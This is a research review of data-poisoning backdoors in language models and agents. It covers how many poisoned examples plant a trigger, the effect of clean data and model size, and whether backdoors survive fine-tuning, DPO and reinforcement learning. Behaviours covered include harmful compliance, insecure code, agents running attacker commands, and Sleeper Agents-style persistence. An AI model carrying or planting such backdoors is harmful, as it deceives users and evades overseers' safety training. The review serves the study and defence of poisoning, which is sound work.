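| Poisoned lists | L with a = 50, c = 1,500, q = 1 | German answers at the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.21 | 0% |
| 500 | 0.25 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 0.30 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 0.50 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.76 | 72.0% |

L predicts only how strongly the student leans towards German, not the percentage of German answers, and its constants were not fitted to the data. It gets the order right, but it rises smoothly from 400 to 500 poisoned lists, whereas the behaviour appears quite suddenly. Something outside the formula must explain why a weak leaning produces no German answers at all.

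The formula also puts the peak in the wrong place. For a dataset of fixed size, L is highest at a poisoned share of about √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% when q = 1. The clean and poisoned number lists had nearly identical prompts, so q should have been close to 1, yet the peaks were at 30% and 35%. A peak at 30% would require a q of 0.18. In the bird experiment with Qwen3-8B, the peaks were lower still, between 2% and 15%.

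Some results contradict the formula. Without clean data, the formula caps L at a/(a + c), about 0.03, however much poison there is. But Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, learned the German backdoor from poison alone once there was enough of it. Its best rate averaged 26% with 50,000 poisoned lists, 76% with 100,000 and 100% with 200,000, and other names never triggered the backdoor. The model needed contrasting data only when there were between a few thousand and about 50,000 poisoned lists.

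More data of both kinds should also always raise L. In another experiment, with a misaligned model as the teacher, 4,743 poisoned lists mixed with 95,257 clean ones gave a rate of 70%, but 150,000 of each gave a rate of 26%.

### What the effect depends on

Unrelated clean data usually did little. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German backdoor disappeared. In the bird experiment with Qwen3-8B, general instructions never produced more than one 19th-century answer in 200. Clean data more similar to the poisoned examples worked better. With 200 poisoned and 4,800 clean examples, modern names for the same birds gave a rate of 60.1%, compared with 39.8% for other names from the old book. The reward-hacking experiment was a partial exception. One set of general instructions raised the rate from 6.7% to 9.7%, although the rate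 with maths problems was 6.0%.

In the regression model, unrelated data has a q of zero and leaves L unchanged. In practice, it may weaken the backdoor somewhat. With 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists, 33.6% of the answers to Michael were in German. Replacing half of the clean lists with general instructions lowered this to 28.4% when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers to those instructions, and to 10.4% when the answers came from the dataset. The formula predicts a much smaller drop from losing 10,000 contrasting lists.

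Too much contrasting data can also undo the effect when poison is scarce. This happened with 500 poisoned lists, about the minimum for Qwen3-8B, once there was less than one poisoned list per batch on average. The digit classifier showed a weaker version. With 50 poisoned images, the rate fell from 13.0% to 9.3% as the clean images increased from 5,000 to 9,000, at which point there was less than half a poisoned image per batch on average. The formula can't reproduce this because it doesn't include batches.

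The optimizer mattered more than the formula suggests. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, Gemma's best rates in one setting were between 88% and 98%. With plain SGD, the rate was 0% at all three learning rates the researchers tried. In the bird experiment, the student trained with SGD picked up a little of the 19th-century persona, but showed it about equally with the trigger (8.8%) and without it (10.1%), so it had learned something from the poison but failed to single out the trigger. Adam's larger updates to rarely used weights may have helped, or the SGD runs may have trained too little.

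All the language models were small, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers mostly trained them with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them, built from two thin matrices. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning but restricts how the model can change.

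Gemma also learned the German backdoor without LoRA, in all nine runs where the researchers trained all its weights. In six of those runs the behaviour later vanished completely, between the seventh and sixteenth epochs, while it lasted in all nine comparable LoRA runs. The two sets of runs used different learning rates, so LoRA may not explain the difference. Nobody has tested the effect in pretraining.

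### Contrast in the experiments of Souly and colleagues

It's tempting to apply this explanation to the fixed number that Souly and colleagues found, but most of their clean data was unrelated to the poison. In the Llama experiment, only the matched refusals were contrasting data, so their number always equalled the poison count, k. If the harmless instructions have a q of zero and the refusals a q of 1, the formula becomes

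L = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + k))

and the size of the dataset drops out. The regression model is therefore compatible with a fixed count, but only because it treats the harmless instructions as irrelevant. That is much the same as the explanation that clean data rarely contradicts the trigger. If those instructions had provided useful contrast, the attack success rate should have risen as the researchers added more of them. According to the formula they fitted, it fell slightly.

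The German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo is a better candidate because its clean data consisted of the same kind of questions as the poison. If the smallest dataset, with more than 900 clean questions, already contained enough contrast, the regression model predicts that the number of poisoned examples needed would be nearly constant. That number would also be nearly constant if the clean data never contradicted the trigger, so these runs can't distinguish the two explanations.

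In pretraining, the model learned to predict each whole document, so even the poisoned documents trained it on normal text before the trigger and the attacker's text after it. In the number-list experiments, the model learned only from the answers. This difference may be why Pythia could learn a hidden backdoor from batches of only poisoned documents. Lookalike triggers set off the backdoor more often at first, but Souly and colleagues found that resuming clean pretraining rapidly reduced this problem.

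More refusals in the training data could strengthen or weaken the Llama result. The regression model implies that they would help tie compliance to the trigger, but they would also be conflicting data because they train the model to refuse. In the number-list experiment, the effect of contrast was still stronger when clean lists outnumbered poisoned ones by about 150 to one, but the student had no prior tendency to refuse Michael's requests.

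Another experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* looks more like an ordinary backdoor, because the poison, 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, openly showed bad behaviour. Without a trigger, training on it made 19% to 25% of the model's answers to other questions harmful or hostile. Mixing in 30,000 general instructions as clean data cut this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the level of the original model. When the poisoned examples carried a trigger, an instruction to be malicious, the rate after the same mixing was 49% to 54% with the trigger and 3.3% to 5.4% without it. That trigger openly asks for bad behaviour, but a meaningless tag also worked, with rates of 39% to 44% after training on 6,000 poisoned examples. In separate runs with the malicious instruction and no clean data, 200 poisoned examples produced a rate of at least 44%, so this backdoor didn't need clean data to form.

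## Whether model size and the behaviour taught change the number needed

The number of poisoned examples that was enough to install a backdoor ranged from about 30 to more than 1,000 across experiments that used different models and taught different behaviours. Both differences could affect the number. If larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples, their size could have offset some of the effect of diluting the poison with clean data in pretraining. And if the number is small only when the model can already do what the attacker wants, the best-known figures may not apply to more complicated behaviours.

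### Growing the model along with the data

In their main pretraining runs, Souly and colleagues gave larger models more data, as developers usually do. To see how the two could cancel out, suppose that the required number of poisoned documents rises with the amount of data, N, and falls with the number of parameters, M:

k\* ∝ N^a / M^b

When the amount of data N grows in proportion to model size M, only the difference a − b affects k\*, the number of poisoned examples needed. Across the four main sizes, k\* rose by a factor of less than 2.5 while the data grew by a factor of 22. This puts a − b below about 0.30 but doesn't limit a itself. If a and b were both 1, k\* would be the same across these runs, even though success for any given model would depend entirely on the poisoned share of its data.

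The runs with half and double the usual data help separate the effect of model size (M) from that of the amount of training data (N). The 600-million-parameter model trained on about 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model on about 20, 40 and 80 billion, so N varies fourfold within each model while M stays constant. At every setting, 100 poisoned documents failed to install the backdoor and 250 succeeded, so the number needed rose by less than a factor of 2.5 as N quadrupled. If that number scales as N^a, 4^a must be below 2.5, so a is below about 0.66.

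This limit still allows the required number to grow with the square root of the amount of training data. For example, every run would have had the same result if a model needed 120 poisoned documents with half the usual data, 170 with the usual amount and 240 with double. If b were also 0.5, those three numbers would apply to models of every size.

With 500 poisoned documents, the ranges of results for all the models and amounts of data overlapped throughout training when compared at the same number of poisoned documents seen. If the double-data runs had needed twice as many poisoned documents as the half-data runs, they should have learned the backdoor noticeably later. But each range covers only three random seeds, so a smaller delay could have gone unnoticed. Souly and colleagues allow that model size may have contributed, if extra clean data weakens the poison at least slightly.

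Fine-tuning gives a much tighter limit on a because the model stayed the same while the data grew a hundredfold. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the required number rose by a factor of at most 1.8, so a was at most about 0.13. The formula for Llama gives an average value of about 0.02 over the same range. Model size therefore can't explain why the number stayed nearly fixed in fine-tuning. It could still explain part of the pattern in pretraining, where nobody has varied the data a hundredfold for one model.

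### Do larger models need fewer poisoned examples?

Wan and colleagues tested the effect of model size directly in 2023 by training different models on the same poisoned and clean data, with 100 falsely labelled examples and the trigger "James Bond". Their 3-billion-parameter model misjudged more than twice as many texts as their 770-million-parameter one, and larger models needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. But in their second attack, which aimed to ruin the model's output, the largest model (11 billion parameters) was the least susceptible.

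These mixed results led Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, to run a larger comparison. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned, and the models saw each poisoned example five times. One set of poisoned examples taught compliance with harmful requests, another taught hostility towards a politician, and the third planted a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

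On average, larger models picked up more of the unwanted behaviour. For harmful requests, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about 0.15 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, if the regression uses the natural logarithm. The trend was also statistically significant for political bias. For the code backdoor, the only one of the three behaviours with a separate trigger, the trend was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.13).

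Google's Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend on the first two tasks. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the way Google trained it may be responsible, or that its smallest version is unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma-2, the trend for the code backdoor became significant from the second epoch on, but this support is weaker because they singled out the series after seeing the results.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that the general trend may arise because larger models learn from fewer examples of any kind, or because training removes safety behaviour from them more easily. Only the first explanation could have offset dilution in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, because those models had no safety training to remove.

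In a newer test, *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 agents of four sizes with 200 poisoned examples each. The attack success rate was 47% at 3 billion parameters and 99.7% at 7, 14 and 32 billion. But 100 examples were already enough for a high success rate in this setting, so the test could hardly show whether the largest models need fewer.

Tan and colleagues found about the same threshold for their "Sure" response at 1 and 8 billion parameters. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger and found that Gemma-3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters could all learn it. In a separate test, it reported an average attack success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples. In the pretraining experiments of Hu and colleagues, attack success did not rise steadily with model size, and the amount of training data again differed between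 models.

Larger models seem to learn some backdoors from fewer examples. But this effect would have to be fairly regular to offset dilution across a 22-fold range of model sizes, and the direct tests don't show such regularity.

### Linking a trigger to an existing ability

A chat model can already respond in many ways. Llama can follow instructions and learned a good deal about harmful subjects in pretraining, but its safety training taught it to refuse certain requests. The poison in the Llama experiment therefore only had to teach it when to comply, not how to write an answer. GPT-3.5-turbo could likewise already write German.

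On this view, most of the required behaviour is already in the model, and the poisoned examples only have to link it to the trigger. Gibberish output is also consistent with this, since producing random tokens takes no skill. A behaviour that the model can't yet perform could need far more examples, because they would have to teach the skill as well as the link.

Souly and colleagues classify behaviours differently, by whether a model would already show them at that stage of training. For a freshly pretrained model, they call harmful continuations "in-distribution" and a sudden switch to German "out-of-distribution". But a model may be able to do something it wouldn't normally do. The German backdoor teaches the model a new response that uses a skill it already has, so the small number of poisoned examples needed doesn't show that a new skill could be taught with as few.

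The argument explains why the number of poisoned examples is small better than it explains why the number stays the same as clean data grows. A link between a trigger and an existing behaviour could still fade as clean training continues. Still, the evidence hints that the behaviour taught may matter. Some of the strongest evidence that the share of data matters comes from models learning new content, such as the invented biographies of Gu, Lyu and colleagues and the inserted texts in *Hubble*, while the strongest evidence for a fixed count comes from redirecting abilities the models already had. These experiments differ in many other ways, and none took a backdoor that required a new skill and diluted its examples a hundredfold with clean data.

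### What a one-word answer reveals

The "Sure" experiment of Tan and colleagues is the most direct support for the existing-ability argument, because the one-word poisoned answers could not show the model how to write a harmful one. If a harmful answer comes only after "Sure", its probability on a triggered request is

P(harmful answer) = P("Sure") × P(harmful answer after "Sure")

The poison teaches only the first factor, which was close to 100% in the Llama models with about 50 poisoned examples, whatever the dataset's size. The second factor was 60% to 80%, and the content of those answers must have come from the original model. Without the trigger, the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer than 15% of the same kind of requests.

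After enough poisoned training on harmless requests only, the smaller Llama model reliably produced "Sure" in response to the trigger, but what followed depended on the rest of its training. The model gave harmful answers to only about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with about 5% of those without it.

The attack succeeded about equally often whether the trigger was an everyday word, a rare word or a Chinese character, although the everyday word caused more erratic false activations when there were few poisoned examples.

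The Llama experiment of Souly and colleagues and the "Sure" experiment both trained Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch at the same learning rate, but the first taught complete harmful answers and the second taught a single word. By the fitted formula, the complete answers took about 30 examples to reach an attack success rate of 80%, and "Sure" became reliable at 20 to 50. If the length of the answer determined how many examples the model needed, the one-word answer should have taken far fewer. The similar numbers make more sense if the model mostly had to learn when to respond differently in both cases.

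Tan and colleagues think GPT-3.5-turbo stopped after "Sure" because its stronger safety training separated agreeing to a request from carrying it out. But the poisoned answers also ended after "Sure", so GPT-3.5-turbo may instead have imitated them more exactly than Llama did.

### Similar actions, very different counts

Agents allow a test with more complicated behaviours. Boisvert and colleagues taught theirs to take an unauthorised action in the course of an ordinary task. They worked in two settings, one with software tools and one with web pages:

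| Setting | Clean examples (approximate) | Poisoned examples | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | 4,000 | 40 | 0% |
| Tools | 4,000 | 80 | 1.0% |
| Tools | 4,000 | 100 | 97.1% |
| Web | 45,000 | 225 | First result above zero |
| Web | 45,000 | 454 | 99.1% |

The web agents needed more poisoned examples, but these made up a smaller share of the training data, about 1% compared with 2.5%. The tasks also differed, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of diluting the poison with clean data. The results show that teaching an agent to take an action can require about as few poisoned examples as teaching a chatbot to switch languages.

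Pallakonda and colleagues needed around 1,000 poisoned examples for a similar kind of unrequested action, ten times as many as Boisvert and colleagues. Several differences between the studies could each account for some of this gap. Pallakonda and colleagues used LoRA to train an agent with 4 billion parameters, while Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of agents that were mostly larger. Pallakonda and colleagues also used a date as the trigger, and each clean conversation had a different date in the same place but was otherwise identical to a poisoned one, so the model had to learn a fine distinction. Their result therefore doesn't show that actions by agents always need that many examples, or that the model lacked the skill to perform the action.

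How well a behaviour fits with the clean training may matter more than whether it is new. Boisvert and colleagues also tried to make a web agent leave its task and go to a different page. With about 2,270 poisoned examples (5% of the data), the attack succeeded only 69% of the time, although 454 had been enough for 99% with the first behaviour. Opening a page is among the most basic things a web agent can do, but here it meant abandoning the task, and the clean data consistently taught the agent to continue.

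Results that Bowen and colleagues obtained with OpenAI's models point the same way. With the same range of 25 to 100 poisoned examples, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias, while most of the OpenAI models did not learn the code backdoor at all. Writing insecure code is hardly beyond them. However, the clean examples for the backdoor were secure answers to the same kind of programming task, and those for political bias were excerpts from books. The clean data opposed one behaviour much more directly than the other. (The political bias also had no hidden trigger, which may have made it easier to learn.)

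### Four behaviours in six models

In *ToxScreen*, the widest comparison of behaviours, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models to test methods of finding hidden triggers. The models learned to comply with harmful requests, to label harmful requests as safe, to write in a very negative tone, or to be negative about one named person. For the last behaviour, any mention of the person was the trigger.

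The table gives the ASR of the strongest backdoor for each combination, with the rate without the trigger in brackets:

| Model | Complying | Labelling as safe | Negative tone | Negative about one person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% (11%) | 100% (13%) | 83% (2%) | 95% (0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 85% (1%) | 63% (0%) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 5% (2%) | 92% (3%) |
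| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% (23%) | 15% (1%) | 71% (1%) | 97% (0%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% (45%) | 70% (0%) | 75% (3%) | 55% (0%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% (0%) | 96% (8%) | 8% (1%) | 100% (0%) |

Model size did not predict how well the backdoor for complying with harmful requests worked. With the trigger, the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models complied with 72% to 82% of these requests, but the largest model complied with only 40%, and the backdoor was weak in the two smallest. Gemma-3-12B's high figure also overstates the trigger's effect, because the model complied with 45% of harmful requests without it. The trigger added 34 percentage points, compared with 63 in OLMo-3-7B.

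A lack of ability can't explain the failures either. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.3-70B almost never produced the negative tone, yet both were negative about the named person at least 92% of the time, so they could evidently write negative text. Llama-3.1-8B was the model most likely to comply after the trigger, but it rarely learned to give the one-word label "safe". Even a high rate doesn't always mean that a model learned the intended trigger. In Qwen3-4B, 97% of randomly chosen tokens also changed the label.

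Hughes and colleagues poisoned a fixed percentage of the data (1%, 5% or 10%), and used 10% for most models. From their description of the data, 10% is roughly 70 to 110 poisoned examples. That is close to the number needed to create a backdoor in several other fine-tuning experiments, so small differences in training could determine whether one formed.

The experiments differed in many ways. Training lasted between one and six epochs, with more epochs for the two negative behaviours. Some models were trained with LoRA and others by updating all their weights, but the largest always used LoRA. The models came from different developers, and the strongest backdoor in each cell could have a different kind of trigger. The results therefore don't establish how many examples each behaviour needs, but they are hard to reconcile with any simple rule based only on a model's size or on whether it already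 has the ability.

### A test with graded novelty

A cleaner experiment would change only the behaviour and keep the model, trigger, clean data and number of poisoned examples fixed. The poisoned answers could give the same content in ordinary German, in a strict verse form, or in an invented language with its own vocabulary. Keeping the content the same would help separate the effect of the behaviour's novelty from the effect of how strongly training on the clean data counteracts it.

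Before any poisoning, the researchers would ask the original model directly to produce each form and measure how well it did. This would measure novelty independently of the result they want to explain. They would choose a poison count just high enough for the German backdoor to work, then record separately how often the trigger made the model attempt each form and how often it succeeded. If the model only lacked the skill to write the invented language, it should attempt that language about as often as German, but do it badly.

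Another control would be to teach a second copy of the model the invented language in advance, for use only when a user asks for it. If the invented-language backdoor needed more poisoned examples because the language was new to the model, this copy should need about as many as the German backdoor. If it still needs many more, something else about the behaviour must explain the difference.

Repeating the experiment with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 clean examples would show whether the novelty of the behaviour also affects how much clean data dilutes the poison. If the number of poisoned examples needed grew with the dataset for the invented language but stayed flat for German, the fixed count would apply to redirecting existing abilities and not to teaching new ones. Training several sizes of model from one series on the same datasets would separately measure the effect of model size.

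## Whether the backdoor survives later clean training

Developers usually keep training a model after the stage that an attacker poisoned. A pretrained model goes through fine-tuning and often reinforcement learning before release, and a company that downloads an open model may fine-tune it again. A backdoor threatens users only if it survives this later training, a property called persistence.

Clean data that comes after the poison is different from clean data mixed in with it. When k poisoned examples are at random positions, on average only 1/(k + 1) of the training run follows the last one. With 250 poisoned documents, that is 0.4% of the run, whether the run uses 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. The model therefore trains on poison almost until the end of the run, but a later clean stage contains none. Even if a backdoor withstands any amount of dilution, that later stage could still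 remove it before the model is released.

### The order of the data

In their Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues trained the model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and varied the order of the data. They placed the poisoned examples and the matching refusals at random positions among the harmless instructions, before all of them, or after all of them. The backdoor worked best when the order was random. Placing the poison at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but placing it at the start mostly failed.

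When the poisoned examples came first, the backdoor faded during the clean training that followed. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The clean examples were all harmless instructions, with no triggers, harmful requests or refusals, so the backdoor faded without any of them contradicting it.

This doesn't fit the simplest model of forgetting, in which every clean step removes the same small fraction of the backdoor. Suppose 100 poisoned examples come first, and 100,000 clean ones then reduce the backdoor to the strength that five poisoned examples would give. By the formula fitted to the Llama runs, that means an ASR of about 3% or less. The backdoor has lost 95% of its strength, a factor of 20, and ln 20 is about 3. At the same rate of forgetting, poison at random positions would keep

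(1 − e^(−3)) / 3 = 32%

of its total push. An attacker would then need about three times as many poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 as in one of 1,000. The fitted formula gives 34 instead of 30.

The backdoor must therefore have faded faster when all the poisoned examples came first. Perhaps a backdoor is more fragile when the model learns it in a few consecutive steps. With batches of 32, 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals fill only about six batches when grouped together. When they are scattered randomly among 100,000 examples, nearly every poisoned example is the only one in its batch. Or a new poisoned example may restore a partly faded backdoor more easily than the first examples created it. Neither idea seems to have a published test.

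Twenty poisoned examples left a backdoor when they came before the harmless instructions but not when they came after, which is surprising because forgetting should weaken early poison. Only the order differed, so training on the harmless instructions first must have made the model harder to backdoor with 20 examples, while training on them afterwards didn't completely remove a backdoor that 20 examples had already planted. Consistent with this, it took fewer poisoned examples to plant a backdoor at the end of training when the dataset had 1,000 examples than when it had 10,000.

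Souly and colleagues write that they have no good explanation, but they suggest that training on harmless instructions somehow moves the weights to a point where the backdoor is harder to learn. In their Pythia test, four times as much earlier clean pretraining made no difference. But that test used batches of more than 1,000 poisoned examples, which could have hidden a small increase in resistance. The Llama result suggests that even clean data seen before the poison can raise the number of poisoned examples needed, at least if all the poison arrives at once.

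### Slow fading during pretraining

Pythia's German backdoor lasted longer. Souly and colleagues took a version of the model from near the end of pretraining, trained it on five fully poisoned batches (5,120 examples), and then completed the original schedule with about 1,000 clean batches. The attack success rate declined roughly logarithmically over those million or so clean examples.

A backdoor can last a long time if its ASR falls logarithmically, because each tenfold increase in clean training lowers the ASR by the same number of percentage points. If each drop were ten points, for example, an ASR of 90% after ten clean steps would fall to 80% after 100 steps, 70% after 1,000, and 60% after 10,000.

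However, the learning rate was lowest in this part of the schedule, so each clean step changed the model only slightly. The same number of clean steps at a higher learning rate might have removed more of the backdoor. The model had also been trained on far more poisoned data than Llama, so the two experiments don't show that backdoors from pretraining generally last longer than those from fine-tuning.

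In another test, Souly and colleagues poisoned the halfway version of Pythia with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches. All three mixtures brought the ASR close to 100%, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 clean steps. The ASR at the end of poisoning therefore does not reliably predict how long a backdoor will last. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor more durable.

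Models forget other kinds of training data in a similar way. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reports ten experiments conducted while pretraining a single model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. The model's predictions for a batch of text improved sharply just after it trained on that batch, but much of the improvement then disappeared. The model gained only about one percentage point on test questions that had appeared in the training data four times, compared with 19 points on those that had appeared 144 times. Bordt and Pawelczyk also marked some training text with random noise, and the marks were easier to detect if the text had come late in the run. If backdoors behave the same way, 250 documents near the start of a long run would have less effect than 250 near the end.

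### The first tests of post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiments on whether poison from pretraining survives post-training, the steps that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and harmless answers and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

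Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. The first made some models respond with gibberish to every prompt that contained the trigger. The second made models repeat their prompt, which could reveal private instructions. The third had no trigger and biased models towards certain products or false facts. The fourth was meant to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Post-training removed that behaviour, but the trigger still often made these models write incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have trained long enough to learn such a complicated behaviour.

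The gibberish attack also survived post-training when it was repeated with only 0.001% of the training data poisoned, or about a million tokens. That is only 2.4 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues, so a simple backdoor may not need much more poison to survive than to form. But the total amount of training data was fixed, so survival could equally depend on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned tokens.

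In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues report that the study gave a model from Anthropic's Claude family two kinds of backdoor, and that both survived standard post-training. The backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. As Zhang and colleagues point out, however, the backdoors came from a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data after pretraining. The experiment shows that a firmly established backdoor can survive safety training, but not that a few hundred web pages could create one that does.

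Post-training may mainly remove behaviours that it directly opposes, which would reconcile the 2024 results. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but doesn't specifically discourage gibberish after a strange phrase. Souly and colleagues weakened a German backdoor with about 100 examples of the opposite behaviour, which fits this explanation. However, their Llama backdoor faded during training on harmless instructions alone, which doesn't fit.

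### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning since then

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor, added during fine-tuning, that made models answer harmful requests. In four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean reinforcement learning from human feedback then reduced this rate to near zero. Clean DPO did the same for a backdoor created with only about 22 poisoned examples. Both methods trained the models to prefer harmless answers, the opposite of what the poisoned examples had trained them to do.

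Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the clean training deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it, because they found that further poisoning at the later stage worked much better in models that had previously had the backdoor. With reinforcement learning, neither round of poisoning had much effect on its own, but the two together restored the behaviour.

In agents, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a backdoor and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, worked with three models that repair software. They first planted a backdoor with 2,345 poisoned examples, each paired with a clean version of the same situation. They then gave the models 3,000 clean fine-tuning steps and 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving the task:

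| Model size | ASR after poisoning | ASR after clean fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so the small changes in the last column could easily be chance. The two stages also differed greatly in length. Still, reinforcement learning may have had so little effect because it can only encourage or discourage what the model does during training, and without the trigger, these models never took the attacker's action in the tests. Sanderson and colleagues directly rewarded harmless answers to harmful requests, so their training could weaken the backdoor without showing the model the trigger.

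Zhan and colleagues explain the loss of the backdoor during fine-tuning by the overlap between clean and backdoor gradients. When they measured this overlap after poisoning, it was negative in all three models, so clean steps initially weakened the backdoor on average. They also compared versions of one model that had almost no overlap but differed in initial backdoor strength. After the same clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest. Backdoors with an ASR of 100% can therefore differ greatly in strength, and the difference appears only after further training. However, the overlap describes a single small step and can change over thousands of steps.

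A model may retain some of what it learned about the trigger even after the backdoor behaviour is gone. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored agents on a second backdoor that the defender knew about. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training the agents to ignore the second trigger removed almost all the others. In one agent that now behaved normally, they found that the internal layers still promoted words connected with the original trigger.

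Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that clean reinforcement learning can also revive a nearly dormant backdoor if the hidden behaviour happens to earn reward. It did not revive a backdoor that they had planted more weakly.

### From pretraining to a working agent

Hu and colleagues ran the most demanding test so far, on agents that type commands into a computer. In the main runs, they pretrained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning alone used about 144,000 examples five times each, for a total roughly seven times the 100,000 examples that removed the Llama backdoor.

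The researchers used two kinds of trigger. The ordinary one was a type of text that could occur naturally in a user's request, and the rare one was a string that normal text doesn't contain. The table shows the results at the end of post-training, averaged over three runs:

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
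| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

A pretraining backdoor can therefore survive a complete and otherwise clean training process. Larger models kept more of the backdoor, probably because of their size, since the amount of data here was the same for all of them. Individual runs varied widely around the averages. The three runs of the middle-sized model with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

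The tests of the ordinary and rare triggers used different requests, which may explain why the ordinary trigger did better despite the evidence that rare triggers work better. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where the attacker's command was less out of place, while the rare one appeared in text attached to an unrelated task.

The success rate mostly changed little after fine-tuning, as in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues. In the largest model, the success rate over 32 tries with the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare trigger, the rates at the same stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

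The runs with less poison used the rare trigger in the largest model. The attack succeeded 0.8% of the time with 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01% of the total) and 1.4% of the time with 2,500 (0.0005%), compared with 20.0% in the matching run with 0.1% poison. The rate was zero on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor had survived.

With 2,500 documents, the model ran the attacker's command in only 0.07% of single tries. Successes were concentrated in certain prompts. In the matching run at 0.1%, 3.96% of single tries succeeded. If every try on every prompt had had that same chance, the success rate over 32 tries would have been

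1 − (1 − 0.0396)^32 = 73%

instead of 20.0%.

### Planting a backdoor and making it last

These results are less of a problem for the fixed-count claim than they first appear, because the poisoned documents differed greatly in length. Souly and colleagues backdoored a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents, while 2,500 documents left almost nothing in a smaller model after post-training. Those 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, which is about 500,000 tokens, or 200 per document. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues contained 420,000 tokens. The attack on the smaller model therefore used only about 1.2 times as many poisoned tokens as theirs, and its runs with 250 documents used about an eighth as many.

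Comparing the two studies by token count isn't fair either, because many of the tokens in the gibberish attack were random. The studies also differ in the behaviour, the trigger, the measure and the training that followed. The content of the documents can matter as much as their number. Hu and colleagues compared two styles of poisoned document at the same 0.1% share, using the ordinary trigger and the largest model. The success rates over 32 tries were 92.7% and 3.2%.

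The largest model always trained on 100 billion tokens, so the low-share runs don't test dilution. The number and the share of poisoned documents fell together, and either could explain the drop. Some additional runs gave smaller models less clean data, but their results are too erratic to show which one does. The middle model's 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents came from a run on 40 billion tokens. In the main runs, the same model trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents with the rare trigger, and those documents made up a larger share of its data, but it averaged only 4.0%.

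The fixed-count claim is about how many poisoned examples it takes for a backdoor to work at the end of the poisoned stage. Making it last may take more. Suppose later clean training leaves a fraction r of the backdoor's strength, and that strength grows in proportion to the number of poisoned examples. If k\* examples are enough without the later training, the attacker now needs

k\* / r

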